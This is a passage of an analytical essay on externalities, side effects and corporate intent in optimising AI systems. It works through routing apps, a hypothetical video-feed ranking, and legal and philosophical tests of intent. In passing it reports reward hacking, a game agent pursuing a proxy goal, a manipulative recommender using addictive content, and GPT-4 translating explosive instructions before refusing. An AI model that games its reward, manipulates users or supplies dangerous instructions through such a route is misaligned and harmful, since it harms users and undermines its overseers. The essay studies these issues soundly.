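A pecuniary externality is an effect on other people that works only through market prices. Suppose a new supplier's cheaper method lowers the price of a good from 10 to 9, and the older suppliers still sell 100 units. They lose 100, which their customers gain. Pigou called it a fallacy to count the older suppliers' loss as a social cost of the new method. He pointed out that counting it would create a case for making railways compensate canals and for holding back electric light to protect gasworks. In 1931 the economist Jacob Viner separated price effects from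 direct effects such as smoke. According to Berta, most later definitions of externality cover only direct effects.

Arrow (1970), in *Political and Economic Evaluation of Social Effects and Externalities*, states the general theorem behind this. If markets are universal, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no change can make one person better off without making another worse off. Markets are universal, roughly, when people buy everything that affects their welfare at a price and no firm's production possibilities depend on what others decide. A price change can then redistribute income, perhaps harshly, but it does not waste anything. Arrow adds that the theorem is no reason to accept the market's results if the distribution of income is unacceptable.

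Markets are not universal, however. Arrow notes that most trades in future goods have no market today, and the same is true of many kinds of insurance. When markets are missing, price effects can be inefficient. Suppose a tenant has an even chance of losing her job next year and cannot insure against it. An extra dollar is worth 3 units of well-being to her if she loses the job and 1 if she keeps it, while her landlord values a dollar at 1 in both cases. If rents were a dollar lower in the bad case and two dollars higher in the good one, she would gain 3 units in the bad case and lose 2 in the good one, while the landlord would lose 1 and gain 2. Each would gain half a unit on average. They could already have made such a trade if there were an insurance market. Because there is none, any decision that shifts rents in this direction, such as what kind of housing to build, affects efficiency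 in a way that the builder has no reason to consider.

The theorem also assumes that buyers and sellers take prices as given, so it does not cover a seller who can set them, which matters for pricing algorithms.

### Where the two notions come apart

Three facts about a harm are easy to confuse. The objective may omit the harm. The omission may be a misspecification, which is a gap between the written objective and what the designer wanted. The harm may also fall on outsiders who neither agreed to it nor received compensation.

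| Case | Objective omits the harm | Misspecification | Externality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot breaks its owner's vase | Yes | Yes | No |
| A delivery robot breaks a stranger's vase, to its owner's dismay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A factory's control system maximises profit and pollutes the air, as the owner knows | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same system subtracts a small internal charge for pollution and still pollutes | No | No | Yes |
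| A trading program loses its owner's money on a risk that the owner accepted | No | No | No |

When a robot breaks its owner's vase, the owner bears the loss and can also correct the robot's objective. The owner therefore needs no tax as an incentive, and will welcome any technique that helps prevent such mistakes. The owner of a polluting factory has no such reason to act, because the harm falls on other people. Profit was the intended objective, and stating it more exactly would not reduce the pollution. The pollution is hardly an accident, but it is still a side effect in the sense that the objective leaves it out.

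An externality need not be a side effect. For example, the objective of the factory with an internal charge penalises pollution, but by less than the neighbours lose.

In the video feed, the user's loss is a side effect but not an externality, while the non-users' loss is both. Whether either loss is a misspecification depends on what the firm wanted, which we can't determine from the figures in the table.

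### Routing apps

Navigation apps such as Waze, which Google owns, are a real example. Waze looks for fast routes for its users, and some of these run through residential streets. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) cites press reports that Waze sent heavy traffic down unsuitable streets, including one of the steepest in Los Angeles, where drivers spun out and crashed. Waze had no explicit way to collect feedback from non-users affected by its routes. Some residents improvised one by reporting closures and heavy traffic on their own streets so that the app would send drivers elsewhere. *POTs*, by the same group (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018), adds that heavy use of such apps can worsen congestion for all drivers.

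A small model with invented numbers reproduces most of this. A main road takes 20 minutes however many cars use it. A shortcut through a residential street takes 10 minutes plus a tenth of a minute for each car on it. Each car also exposes the residents to noise and danger, a harm equivalent to 4 minutes of a driver's time.

| Cars on the shortcut | Minutes each driver saves | Total saved by drivers | Cost to residents | Net gain |
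|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| 30 | 7 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| 60 | 4 | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

An app that always offers each user the fastest route will keep sending cars down the shortcut until it is no faster than the main road, which happens at 100 cars if that many drivers use the app. The drivers then save no time, and the residents have 100 cars passing their homes. The best number of cars on the shortcut would be 50 for drivers as a group, and 30 for drivers and residents together.

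Each extra car imposes two external costs. It slows every other car on the shortcut by a tenth of a minute, and it disturbs the residents. At 30 cars, the delay adds up to 3 minutes and the disturbance is equivalent to another 4. A charge worth 7 minutes of a driver's time would make the 13-minute shortcut as attractive as the main road and hold the number of cars at 30. Buchanan recommended something similar for American highways in 1952. According to Marciano, he blamed congestion on the wrong price rather than a shortage of roads, and wanted the price to include the poorer service that each driver causes for the others.

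The app does less harm in the model than Kulynych and colleagues describe. No driver in the model ends up slower than before the app existed, because the main road never slows down. Congestion would worsen for everyone only if something else happened, such as cars from the shortcut holding up the main road when they rejoin it.

In the model, the harm comes from scale. The app's objective stays the same, but the app does more good than harm at 20 cars and a great deal of harm at 100. A designer who tested it on a few hundred users might reasonably have found nothing wrong. The residents' loss is both a side effect and an externality. Whether it was still a misspecification after residents complained and the press reported it is less clear, because by then the company had the chance to decide whether to accept the harm.

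### Researchers who join the two notions

Amodei and colleagues call avoiding side effects "a proxy for the thing we really care about", namely avoiding negative externalities, because nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. The proxy can rule out harmless changes, such as a robot leaving a room tidier than it found it. It can also miss harms, since a camera that records passers-by may harm them considerably while changing almost nothing in the street.

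Their use of "externality" differs slightly from the economist's. They want a system to avoid harming the interests of all other agents, including humans, and the robot's owner is one of those other agents. Breaking the owner's vase therefore harms an outsider if we draw the boundary around the robot, but not if we draw it around the people who decided to use the robot. Economists draw it around the people because a tax or a bargain has to change somebody's incentives. Much of the loose use of "externality" in AI research seems to come from this shift of boundary.

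Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, take the proxy remark as their starting point and put other agents' welfare into the reward. Earlier methods mostly penalised an agent for reducing what it could itself do later. In their basic version, the agent's reward on the step that ends its task is

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward and s′ is the state in which it leaves the world. Each V is a possible measure of how well others can do from that state, P(V) is its probability, and γ discounts the future. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others, respectively, so an agent with α₂ at zero ignores everyone else. Other versions of the formula protect whoever would be worst off, or count only losses relative to the starting state.

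Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated workshop where agents share tools and a single key to the factory. An agent that keeps carrying a tool after it has finished with it stops the others from working. An agent designed to consider the others should weigh the trip back to the toolshed against their need for the tool. Under the basic formula, an agent that expects others to do badly afterwards can avoid the penalty by never finishing its task. The researchers prove that an optimal agent will still finish if it receives a negative reward for every step, future rewards are not discounted and finishing is always possible.

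In the video feed, give the firm's own return a weight of 1, the user's welfare a weight of αᵤ and the non-users' welfare a weight of αₙ. The system then prefers ranking A when

4αᵤ + 5αₙ > 3

Setting αₙ to 1 and αᵤ to 0 has the same effect as the charge of 5. With equal weights, A wins above one third, which is also the threshold for the impact penalty that counts losses from ranking A. So a tax and a change to the reward can lead to the same choice, but a government can impose the tax, while the firm chooses its own coefficients.

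Overdorf and colleagues use "externality" much more widely. They list seven kinds they consider common in systems built to optimise. One of them, disregard for non-users, fits Pigou's account well. Others include the reward hacking described earlier and distributional shift, in which a system performs badly in a setting unlike the one it was trained for. Amodei and colleagues class both as accidents. A cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of removing it mostly harms its owner, so it is hard to see who the third party is.

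They use "externality" this widely because they think people who talk of accidents and design flaws assume that companies would fix the harm if they had the tools, and dismiss the possibility that the design was intentional. That complaint has merit, but relabelling every failure as an externality does not answer it, because a firm has an incentive to fix a fault that costs it money.

Kulynych and colleagues offer a measurement. They imagine a provider that wants both revenue and social benefit. It sets aside any design that another could improve on in one respect without loss in the other, and from the rest it picks the one with the highest social benefit by its own estimate. Call this design θ\*, and call θ° the design that it would have picked with a correct estimate. If B is the true social benefit, then

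ΔB = B(θ\*) − B(θ°)

and the system has a negative externality when ΔB is below zero. They compare this with Pigou's gap between social and private costs. Suppose the platform mistakes watch time for benefit to the user and forgets about non-users. It picks ranking B, which is worth 4 − 5 = −1 to people other than the firm. Ranking A would have been worth 8 to them, so ΔB is −9. For one class of utility functions they also show that the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the estimate, so that halving a small error would cut the loss to about a quarter.

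The figure of −9 adds the user's loss to the non-users', so it doesn't separate harm to customers from harm to outsiders. The formula also counts an externality only when the provider makes a mistake, because ΔB is zero for this provider whenever its estimate is right. It therefore misses a case that Kulynych and colleagues describe, in which a fully informed provider can still cause externalities because the system's purpose is harmful. Their example is a face recognition system for surveillance that treats every skin colour equally.

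*Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) continues this habit by proposing to treat the unintended consequences of optimisation in society as externalities. One of its examples is a company that assigns its staff time slots at the water cooler, which shortens the queue but ends the conversations there. The loss of collaboration harms both the employees and the company. This is a good example of an objective that omits something valuable, but a poor example of an externality, because the company bears much of the harm itself and can abolish the slots. The paper attributes such outcomes to ignorance, error and a preference for short-term goals, none of which describes a factory owner who knowingly pollutes.

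### Deceived customers and rejected applicants

Korinek and Balwit define the term almost as broadly as Meade. For them, an externality exists whenever an AI system affects others without their agreement and without compensation from whoever benefits. Their examples include surveillance and the weakening of democratic processes, which fit the narrower definition at least where the people affected are not users. But they also include a system that tricks consumers into buying something and one that unfairly rejects job or loan applicants.

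A deceived customer is not a bystander in Pigou's sense, because she paid for the service. On Meade's wording she may count as bearing an externality, since she did not fully consent, so the broad use of the term has a respectable source. But the usual remedy for an externality suits her badly. A tax on each deception would go to the state, leave her uncompensated and let the firm keep deceiving people as long as it paid the tax. A refund and a ban on the practice would serve her better. Both repair the dealing between the firm and the customer, a kind of repair Pigou thought impossible when the harm falls on outsiders.

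The rejected applicant is a harder case because no transaction took place. Apart from the effort of applying, she is no worse off than if she had never applied, so the decision harms her only in comparison with a fair assessment. She is still more like a customer than like someone living beside a factory, because she approached the firm, it made a decision about her, and discrimination law can give her a claim against it. Her family also lose by the decision, but they are third parties.

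Korinek and Balwit also count the fall in wages when AI systems displace workers as an externality, and they correctly label it pecuniary. They include it because society may care about inequality, which is consistent with Arrow's caution about the distribution of income. They do not want to eliminate every externality. For example, they accept that a corporation may take customers from a rival by improving its AI system, as long as the corporation obeys the law and consumers benefit. Pigou took the same view of railways and canals.

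On balance, the narrow definition is more useful for sorting harms, because customers can often quit, complain or sue, while outsiders usually have no relationship with the firm to end. But the line between the two groups is not always sharp. A user who accepts terms of service without reading them has agreed to something, though how much is debatable.

### Whether an externality has to be unintended

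Arrow's notation covers any action that affects someone else's utility without a price, whether the effect is a by-product or an attack. Several economists have found this too permissive. Berta quotes Ezra Mishan, who insisted that an external effect is an "unintended or incidental by-product of some otherwise legitimate activity". Mishan pointed out that gradually poisoning his mother-in-law would affect her consumption but is not what anyone means by a spillover. William Baumol and Wallace Oates likewise excluded the case of a driver who deliberately splashes mud on a pedestrian he dislikes.

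Mishan also wanted to exclude feelings such as envy of other people's good fortune, because he did not think governments should act on them. The definition of externality matters to economists partly because whatever it includes becomes a candidate for a tax or a rule.

An effect can be foreseen and still be "unintended" in this sense. Baumol and Oates require only that the person acting chooses "without particular attention" to the effect on others. Berta explains that a manufacturer who knows exactly what a polluting process emits can still fit this description, because it chose the process for being cheap, not for being dirty. On this reading, a platform imposes an externality on non-users if it knows that ranking B makes politics more hostile and uses it for the revenue. If the platform spread hostility in order to hurt non-users, the harm would fall outside the definition, even if they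 lost the same 5.

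## Harms that the firm intends or accepts

A platform that spreads hostility to hurt people may do the same damage as one that spreads it for advertising revenue, and the two may run the same code. They differ in what the people in charge want and know, which does not appear in the system's objective or in a table of gains and losses.

In the running example, non-users lose 5 under ranking B. The firm could have come to use that ranking in at least five ways.

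| What happened at the firm | The loss to non-users |
|---|---|
| The owner dislikes the non-users and wants them to suffer | An aim |
| The firm also sells a stress-relief app and wants upset non-users to buy it | A means |
| Managers want the revenue from longer viewing and are sure that hostility will follow | Foreseen and accepted |
| Staff warn managers that hostility may follow, and the managers go ahead without checking | A risk consciously ignored |
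| Nobody at the firm thinks about non-users, though a careful firm would have | Something the firm should have foreseen |

A firm intends a harm if it wants the harm, either for its own sake or for what it brings. It accepts a harm if its managers are sure the harm will occur and tolerate it. A firm that ignores a warning has accepted only a risk of harm. A firm that never thought about non-users has not accepted harm to them, although we may still blame it for not thinking about them.

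### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Criminal law grades states of mind because it punishes harm done on purpose more severely than the same harm done carelessly. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal law, has four grades. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022), the code has influenced the culpability provisions of twenty-five states.

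A person causes a result purposely if causing it is their "conscious object". They cause it knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should be aware of such a risk but are not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross lapse from the standard of a law-abiding or reasonable person in the same situation. Proof of a more culpable mental state always suffices for a less culpable one, so a person accused of reckless killing can be convicted on proof that they killed purposely.

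Someone who causes harm as a means to an end intends that harm. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes an English case in which a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court found that he intended to corrupt a public official, because that was how his plan worked. By the same reasoning, the firm with the stress-relief app intends to upset non-users even if its managers feel sorry for them. A person can also intend a harm that is unlikely to happen. An assassin who fires from very far away expects to miss, but still intends the death if the shot lands.

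Making politics more hostile is not in itself a crime, so these grades serve here only as vocabulary. They are useful because each needs different evidence. Purpose depends on what managers wanted, knowledge and recklessness on what they believed, and negligence on what they should have noticed.

Scale makes it harder to judge whether a firm causes harm knowingly. Ashton points out that a tiny chance of harm can grow to a high one when an automated system acts many times. Suppose each session on a feed has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming someone. Over five million sessions, the chance of at least one such case is above 99%. Managers who know these figures are practically certain that somebody will be harmed, even though they can't tell who, so they arguably cause the harm knowingly.

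Car makers also know that their products will harm people. The philosopher Philippa Foot points out in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) that most people think it right to raise the level of education in a country, even if statistics predict that suicides will rise as a result. So whether a firm acted wrongly depends not only on whether it knew about the harm, but also on what anyone gained from the firm causing it and whether the firm could have avoided it.

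### Oblique intent

Lawyers use a separate term, oblique intent, for cases where a person does not seek a result but regards it as almost certain. Ashton takes the standard example from the Law Commission, which proposes reforms to English law. The owner of an aircraft puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. He doesn't need the passengers to die, but he knows they almost certainly will if the bomb explodes.

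In England and Wales, a jury may find that a defendant intended to kill even if killing was not his purpose, but only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and he realised this. The *Model Penal Code* classes the same state of mind as knowledge and reserves the word "intentionally" for purpose. An English lawyer can therefore say that a bomber who knew his bomb would kill bystanders intended their deaths, while an American lawyer who follows the Code would say that he caused them knowingly. Some disputes about whether a company "intended" a harm are probably only disagreements about which definition to use.

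An unreliable bomb is a harder case. In a companion paper, Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, supposes that the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The deaths are then unlikely, but they are certain if the owner's plan succeeds. Ashton's definition covers this case by counting a side effect as obliquely intended if either of two probabilities is high enough:

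P(harm | action) > C  or  P(harm | action and intended result) > C

C is a threshold that a court would presumably set close to 1. For the unreliable bomb, the two probabilities are 0.015 and 1, so the owner obliquely intends the deaths.

Suppose a platform's managers think a redesign has a 30% chance of increasing viewing time, and are sure that hostility will rise if it does and not otherwise. Under Ashton's definition, they obliquely intend the rise in hostility because it is certain to happen if the redesign works as they hope, even though a 30% overall chance of harm sounds like recklessness.

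Ashton's definition of direct intent, the legal term for intending something as an aim or a means, is less convincing. Ashton counts a foreseeable result as directly intended if the agent aimed at it or had an alternative that was less likely to cause it. A firm that foresaw the harm of ranking B could have chosen ranking A, so it would directly intend a loss it never wanted. The bomber would directly intend the deaths too, since he could have left the bomb at home. Ashton's defence is that courts can't observe a defendant's aim and have to infer it from the action. That is reasonable as a rule of evidence, but as a definition it removes the difference between wanting a result and accepting it.

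### Double effect and the closeness problem

Many philosophers and Catholic theologians think it matters morally whether a harm is intended or only foreseen. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. In this doctrine, a side effect is an effect that is neither the agent's end nor a means to it. In AI research, it is an effect that the system's objective leaves out, so a harm can be a side effect in one sense and not the other.

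The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* compares two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The other bombs a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians will die. Supporters of the doctrine hold that only the attack on the military target can be permissible, because the first pilot needs the civilians to die.

The doctrine does not excuse every unintended harm. Its traditional form requires the good effect to be important enough to justify the bad one, and plausible versions also require the agent to minimise the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. Ranking B does badly on both requirements, because the firm gains 3 while other people lose 9, and the less harmful ranking A is available.

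Foot makes a similar point with a real case in which merchants sold cooking oil that they knew was poisonous. She compares them with imaginary gravediggers who are short of work and pass on the same oil to get orders for graves. Only the gravediggers need anyone to die, but Foot thinks that both groups are murderers in morality and in law, and that supporters of double effect need not see any moral difference between them. Earning a living does not justify either kind of killing. So a firm cannot excuse a serious harm just by showing that it accepted the harm without intending it, at least if its only reason was ordinary profit.

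Foot came to prefer a different principle, that the duty not to injure people is generally stronger than the duty to help them. This principle does not excuse the firm either, because ranking B injures non-users, which is worse than failing to help them.

The main objection to double effect is the closeness problem. The doctrine requires separating an agent's means from the harm they involve, and it is unclear how finely one may divide the two. Foot retells a story in which a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the explorers trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite and face rising flood water. Suppose they blow him up and then say that they never intended his death, only to get him out of the opening. Foot finds this ridiculous, but she admits that it is difficult to say how close a harm must be to the means before it counts as part of the plan.

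*Plans and their Accomplishment* gives an equally absurd case. A magnate hires a killer to enter a zoo at night and shoot the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. The killer protests that he intended only to kill a mammal. The objection, as Stuchlik (2021) explains it in *The Closeness Problem*, is that intentions are so fine-grained that an agent hardly ever needs to intend harm as such. Defenders of double effect then need a rule for when a harm is "too close" to what the agent intends to count as incidental, and such a rule has proved extremely difficult to state. Stuchlik tries to answer the objection, but *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that its strongest version, a dilemma, remains unsolved.

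One response, from the philosopher Warren Quinn, is to ask whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and whether this contributes to their harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this replaces the question of whether the agent intends the harm. If the answer to both parts is yes, the harm needs a stronger justification. The explorers involve the fat man in an explosion because they need him moved, so under Quinn's principle they need that stronger justification whether or not they need him dead.

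Quinn's principle seems to give sensible answers for the video feed. The firm draws users into long sessions because those sessions make money, and the sessions leave users worse off than ranking A would. The firm does not involve non-users for any such purpose. But the principle also covers a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others, so it makes his heroic act look like one that needs special justification.

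The encyclopedia reports research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. If a driver diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower, many of us would say that he meant to kill the workman. We may not say so if he did it to save five people. People who dislike a platform may therefore call its harms deliberate for reasons that have little to do with what its managers wanted.

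### Testing intent by guaranteeing the outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a formal test of intention that does not depend on whether anyone approves of the result. In its simplest form, an agent intended to cause an outcome by an action if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome, because the agent would then have had no reason to choose the first action.

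In their arson example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. The test for whether Bob intended an outcome is to suppose that it would happen even if he did nothing. If he would receive the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to collect the money. If the car would be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire for the money, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

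Ward and colleagues refine the test in two steps. The first deals with people who have several reasons for acting, none sufficient alone. For example, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax bill. If she were guaranteed only one of these benefits, keeping the money would still not be as good as giving it. The refined test therefore guarantees a set of outcomes together and keeps that set as small as possible. The set excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives, because the other outcomes are sufficient without it.

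The other refinement deals with chance. Suppose a viewer falls asleep with an app running, and the app counts this as viewing. The recommendation system benefits, but the viewer would have "watched" whatever it showed, so the system did not intentionally cause the viewing on that occasion. The test therefore treats an outcome as guaranteed only in the circumstances where that outcome gives the agent a reason to act as it did.

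In full, the agent's actual policy is π, the alternative is π′, and the agent intends the outcomes Y if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed as it would be under π

and if no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would do. The expectation uses the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong.

In their recommender example, a system earns 1 if a user watches and 0 otherwise. The user wants comedy half the time and drama the other half. The system can show comedy, drama or addictive content, and the user watches anything that is addictive or matches their current preference. Suppose the system always shows addictive content. If the user were guaranteed to watch anyway, any other policy would be just as good, so the system intends for the user to watch.

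A system that learns the user's preference and satisfies it also earns 1 every time and intends the user to watch. The test identifies the same goal in this helpful system as in the manipulative one, so the result does not by itself show that a system is manipulative. In this example, the system has no reason to prefer or avoid addictive content.

### Which effects of ranking B does the firm intend?

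In the running example, the firm has a reason to prefer ranking B, since it earns 13 from B and 10 from A. We assume that managers know these figures and that the whole difference comes from compulsive viewing, in which users watch for longer than they would choose on reflection. For each effect of B, the test is whether the firm would earn at least 13 from A if that effect were guaranteed under A too.

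| Effect guaranteed under ranking A | Firm's return from A | Does the firm intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive viewing | 13 | Yes, as a means |
| Non-users' loss of 5 | 10 | No |
| User's loss of 4 | 10 | No |

If users watched compulsively under A too, the firm would have no reason to switch to B, so compulsive viewing is part of its plan, like the insurance payment in the arson example. If non-users were sure to lose 5 under A, the firm would still earn only 10 and would still prefer B. It therefore does not intend their loss, even if it knows about it in detail, and their loss is like the burning of Alice's car.

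The answer would be different if compulsive viewing accounted for only 2 of the extra 3, and the other 1 came from advertisers paying more for space next to angry posts. Guaranteeing the compulsive viewing alone would raise A's return to 12, which is not enough. Guaranteeing both would raise it to 13, so the firm would intend both. The anger in the posts would then be a means to revenue, but the effect on the neighbours still would not be one.

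In the last row of the table, the firm intends users to watch more than is good for them, but it does not intend them to be worse off. A guaranteed loss of well-being without the extra viewing would earn the firm nothing, because advertisers pay for the viewing. Ward and colleagues prove that an outcome can count as intended only if it lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to the agent's utility. Users' loss of well-being is not on such a path, because it results from the extra viewing but does not contribute to the firm's revenue.

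This is the closeness problem again. The test gives the same result for the explorers in the cave, since guaranteeing the fat man's death without moving him would leave them trapped. It gives a precise answer only after an analyst has decided which outcomes to treat as separate. If the analyst treats "harmful compulsive viewing" as a single outcome, the firm intends a harm, but if the analyst separates viewing time from well-being, the firm intends only the viewing. The test doesn't settle which description is right, and a firm's lawyers will presumably argue for the second.

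One could argue that compulsion is itself a harm because it overrides what users would choose on reflection, so the firm intends to harm users even if their well-being doesn't suffer. This seems right to me when the firm knows it is exploiting weak self-control, but it relies on a moral claim about compulsion that the test was meant to avoid.

Guaranteeing an outcome can also mean imagining something impossible, a problem Ashton raises about an earlier test on which Ward and colleagues build. Applying that test to the bomber means deciding how much he would value an insurance payment for a plane that never exploded. The test is easier to apply to the feed because the firm's return depends only on viewing, but a real company's preferences may not extend to situations that could never arise.

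The test covers only direct intent. Ashton shows that under two earlier tests of this family, the bomber does not count as intending the deaths, and Ward and colleagues say their test also omits indirect intent. A company that passes the test may therefore still have caused harm knowingly.

### The firm and its algorithm

Because the test relies on the agent's beliefs, the firm and the algorithm can have different intentions. Ward and colleagues give the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him this way, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle.

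Now suppose the platform's managers believe that ranking B lengthens sessions by finding better videos. They want longer viewing, but they don't believe that B causes compulsion, so they can't be intending to cause it. The first answer in the table therefore changes from yes to no, although the firm's conduct and earnings are the same.

The algorithm needs its own test, with viewing time as its utility and whatever it has learned as its beliefs.

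| Agent | Longer viewing | Compulsion | Losses to users and non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who know how B works | Intended | Intended as a means | Known but not intended |
| Managers who think B finds better videos | Intended | Not intended | Neither known nor intended |
| A system that predicts only viewing time | Intended | Not intended | Neither known nor intended |

A more capable system might distinguish viewers who enjoy the videos from viewers who can't stop watching. If it showed B because it expected the viewer to be unable to stop, it would intend the compulsion even if the firm's managers didn't know about it.

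Because a system's beliefs are hard to read directly, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural version, in which researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They tested an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end. It was therefore not running there to get the coin, even though its designers had rewarded it for getting the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

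The behavioural test for intent can mislead. GPT-4, an older language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

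A feed could pose a similar problem. If its model never updates, it will keep showing ranking B however the audience changes, so we learn little from this about why it favours B. We may learn more by retraining the model on viewers who would watch everything anyway and checking whether it still favours B.

Ashton notes that an owner who uses an algorithm to commit a crime is guilty in the same way as someone who uses any other tool. The owner's responsibility is harder to establish when the system learned the harmful behaviour by itself. The law can usually punish a person who helps someone else commit a crime, but it does not recognise an algorithm as capable of committing one, so the owner cannot be an accessory. Evidence about what the algorithm was pursuing may still matter, because an owner who could have tested for this will find it harder to claim ignorance.

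### What a company knows

The law often treats a company as if it had a mind. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a "person" can include a corporation. Ashton takes the existence of corporate crimes as a sign that the concept of intent can apply to something other than an individual human, but also mentions the reply that companies consist of humans who have intentions.

A reasonable way to decide what a company knows is to ask what reached the people with the power to change the ranking, and what would have reached them if they had not prevented it. The simplest approach is to count what the managers who choose the ranking know, but knowledge inside a company is often scattered. An engineer may know that ranking B lengthens late-night sessions, a researcher may know that users regret those sessions, and a support team may be answering complaints from non-users. Combining all of this would attribute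 to the company a belief that none of its staff held or could have acted on. Requiring one person to hold all of it would reward companies for keeping their teams apart.

Ashton describes cases in which courts treated wilful blindness, or deliberately avoiding finding out, as equivalent to knowledge. Prosecutors have used the idea against company officers who delegated responsibility to insulate themselves from environmental offences. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. This rule applies to existing facts. A manager who strongly suspects that the feed has already made people more hostile may therefore count as knowing it, but knowledge of future harm still requires practical certainty.

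It also matters when the company knew, because a later discovery can't make an earlier decision intentional. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a case that Ashton discusses, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the going rate after an exchange lost access to its data. The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake. Because the programs always gave the same output for the same input, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, months before the trades.

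Firms rarely leave a commercial feed unchanged for months. They retrain it, measure the results and decide whether to keep it, so one can ask what managers knew at many points after deployment.

### How an accident becomes an accepted harm

Suppose the platform launches ranking B without checking its effect on non-users. Staff later report signs of hostility, and a large experiment eventually confirms them. The probabilities below are invented.

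| Stage | Managers' estimate that B harms non-users | Likely grade if the firm keeps B |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | None made | Negligence, if a reasonable firm would have checked |
| Staff report signs of harm | 30% | Recklessness, if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable |
| An experiment confirms the harm | 98% | Knowledge |

The code, the objective and the firm's returns are the same at every stage. Ward and colleagues' test also gives the same result at each stage, because the firm never needs non-users to suffer. Only the managers' knowledge changes, which is enough to turn an unforeseen harm into an accepted one.

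The firm acts when it keeps ranking B, much as the merchants did when they went on selling oil, although "accepting" a harm may suggest standing by while it happens. Foot describes one kind of allowing as failing to stop a sequence of events that is already under way, such as letting a tap drip. The platform's conduct doesn't fit that description, because the platform runs the servers and ranks every new post itself.

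Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish accidents, in which developers do harm despite good intentions, from indifference, in which a company knows the risk and proceeds. In each of their examples, which come from several industries, a company began with good intentions, learned of the harm and continued. Tobacco companies, for example, learned from internal research that cigarettes cause cancer and kept marketing them for decades. By their account, Ford found that the fuel tank of its Pinto could explode in rear-end collisions, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, and kept producing the car.

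A firm that changes nothing after staff report a harm has not necessarily accepted it. Managers may have good reason to doubt the report, or may be testing a fix that takes months. The alternative might also harm someone else. What managers did in the meantime is better evidence than the delay. For example, a firm that disbands the team that asked for a proper experiment is more likely to have accepted the harm than one that commissions the experiment.

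*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives this kind of conduct its own category in a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI. If no unified group is primarily accountable for the technology, the harm falls under diffusion of responsibility. Otherwise, the category depends on what the creators expected and intended. The harm is bigger than expected if they did not foresee a major impact on society, and worse than expected if they foresaw a major impact but not a substantial risk. If they expected a substantial risk but did not intend the harm, it falls under "willful indifference". Deliberate harms are divided into separate types for criminals and states.

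Willful indifference covers creators who anticipate harm but do not intend it. Critch and Russell describe them as allowing widespread harm "as a side effect of a primary goal like profit or influence", and their examples include pollution, mental illness and misinformation. They use "side effect" much as philosophers do, to mean something the agent foresees but does not aim at, so a harm can be a side effect without being an accident. Amodei and colleagues instead class side effects as accidents.

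The category includes creators who suspect harm as well as those who are sure of it, because they need only expect a "substantial risk", a phrase that the *Model Penal Code* uses for recklessness. In Critch and Russell's own story, the company is closer to suspecting harm than to being sure of it. The company, X-corp, uses automated experiments to expand its user base. Some employees complain that nobody is adequately checking whether the process benefits users, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. X-corp continues after an outside audit finds no conclusive evidence because the system is too opaque to analyse.

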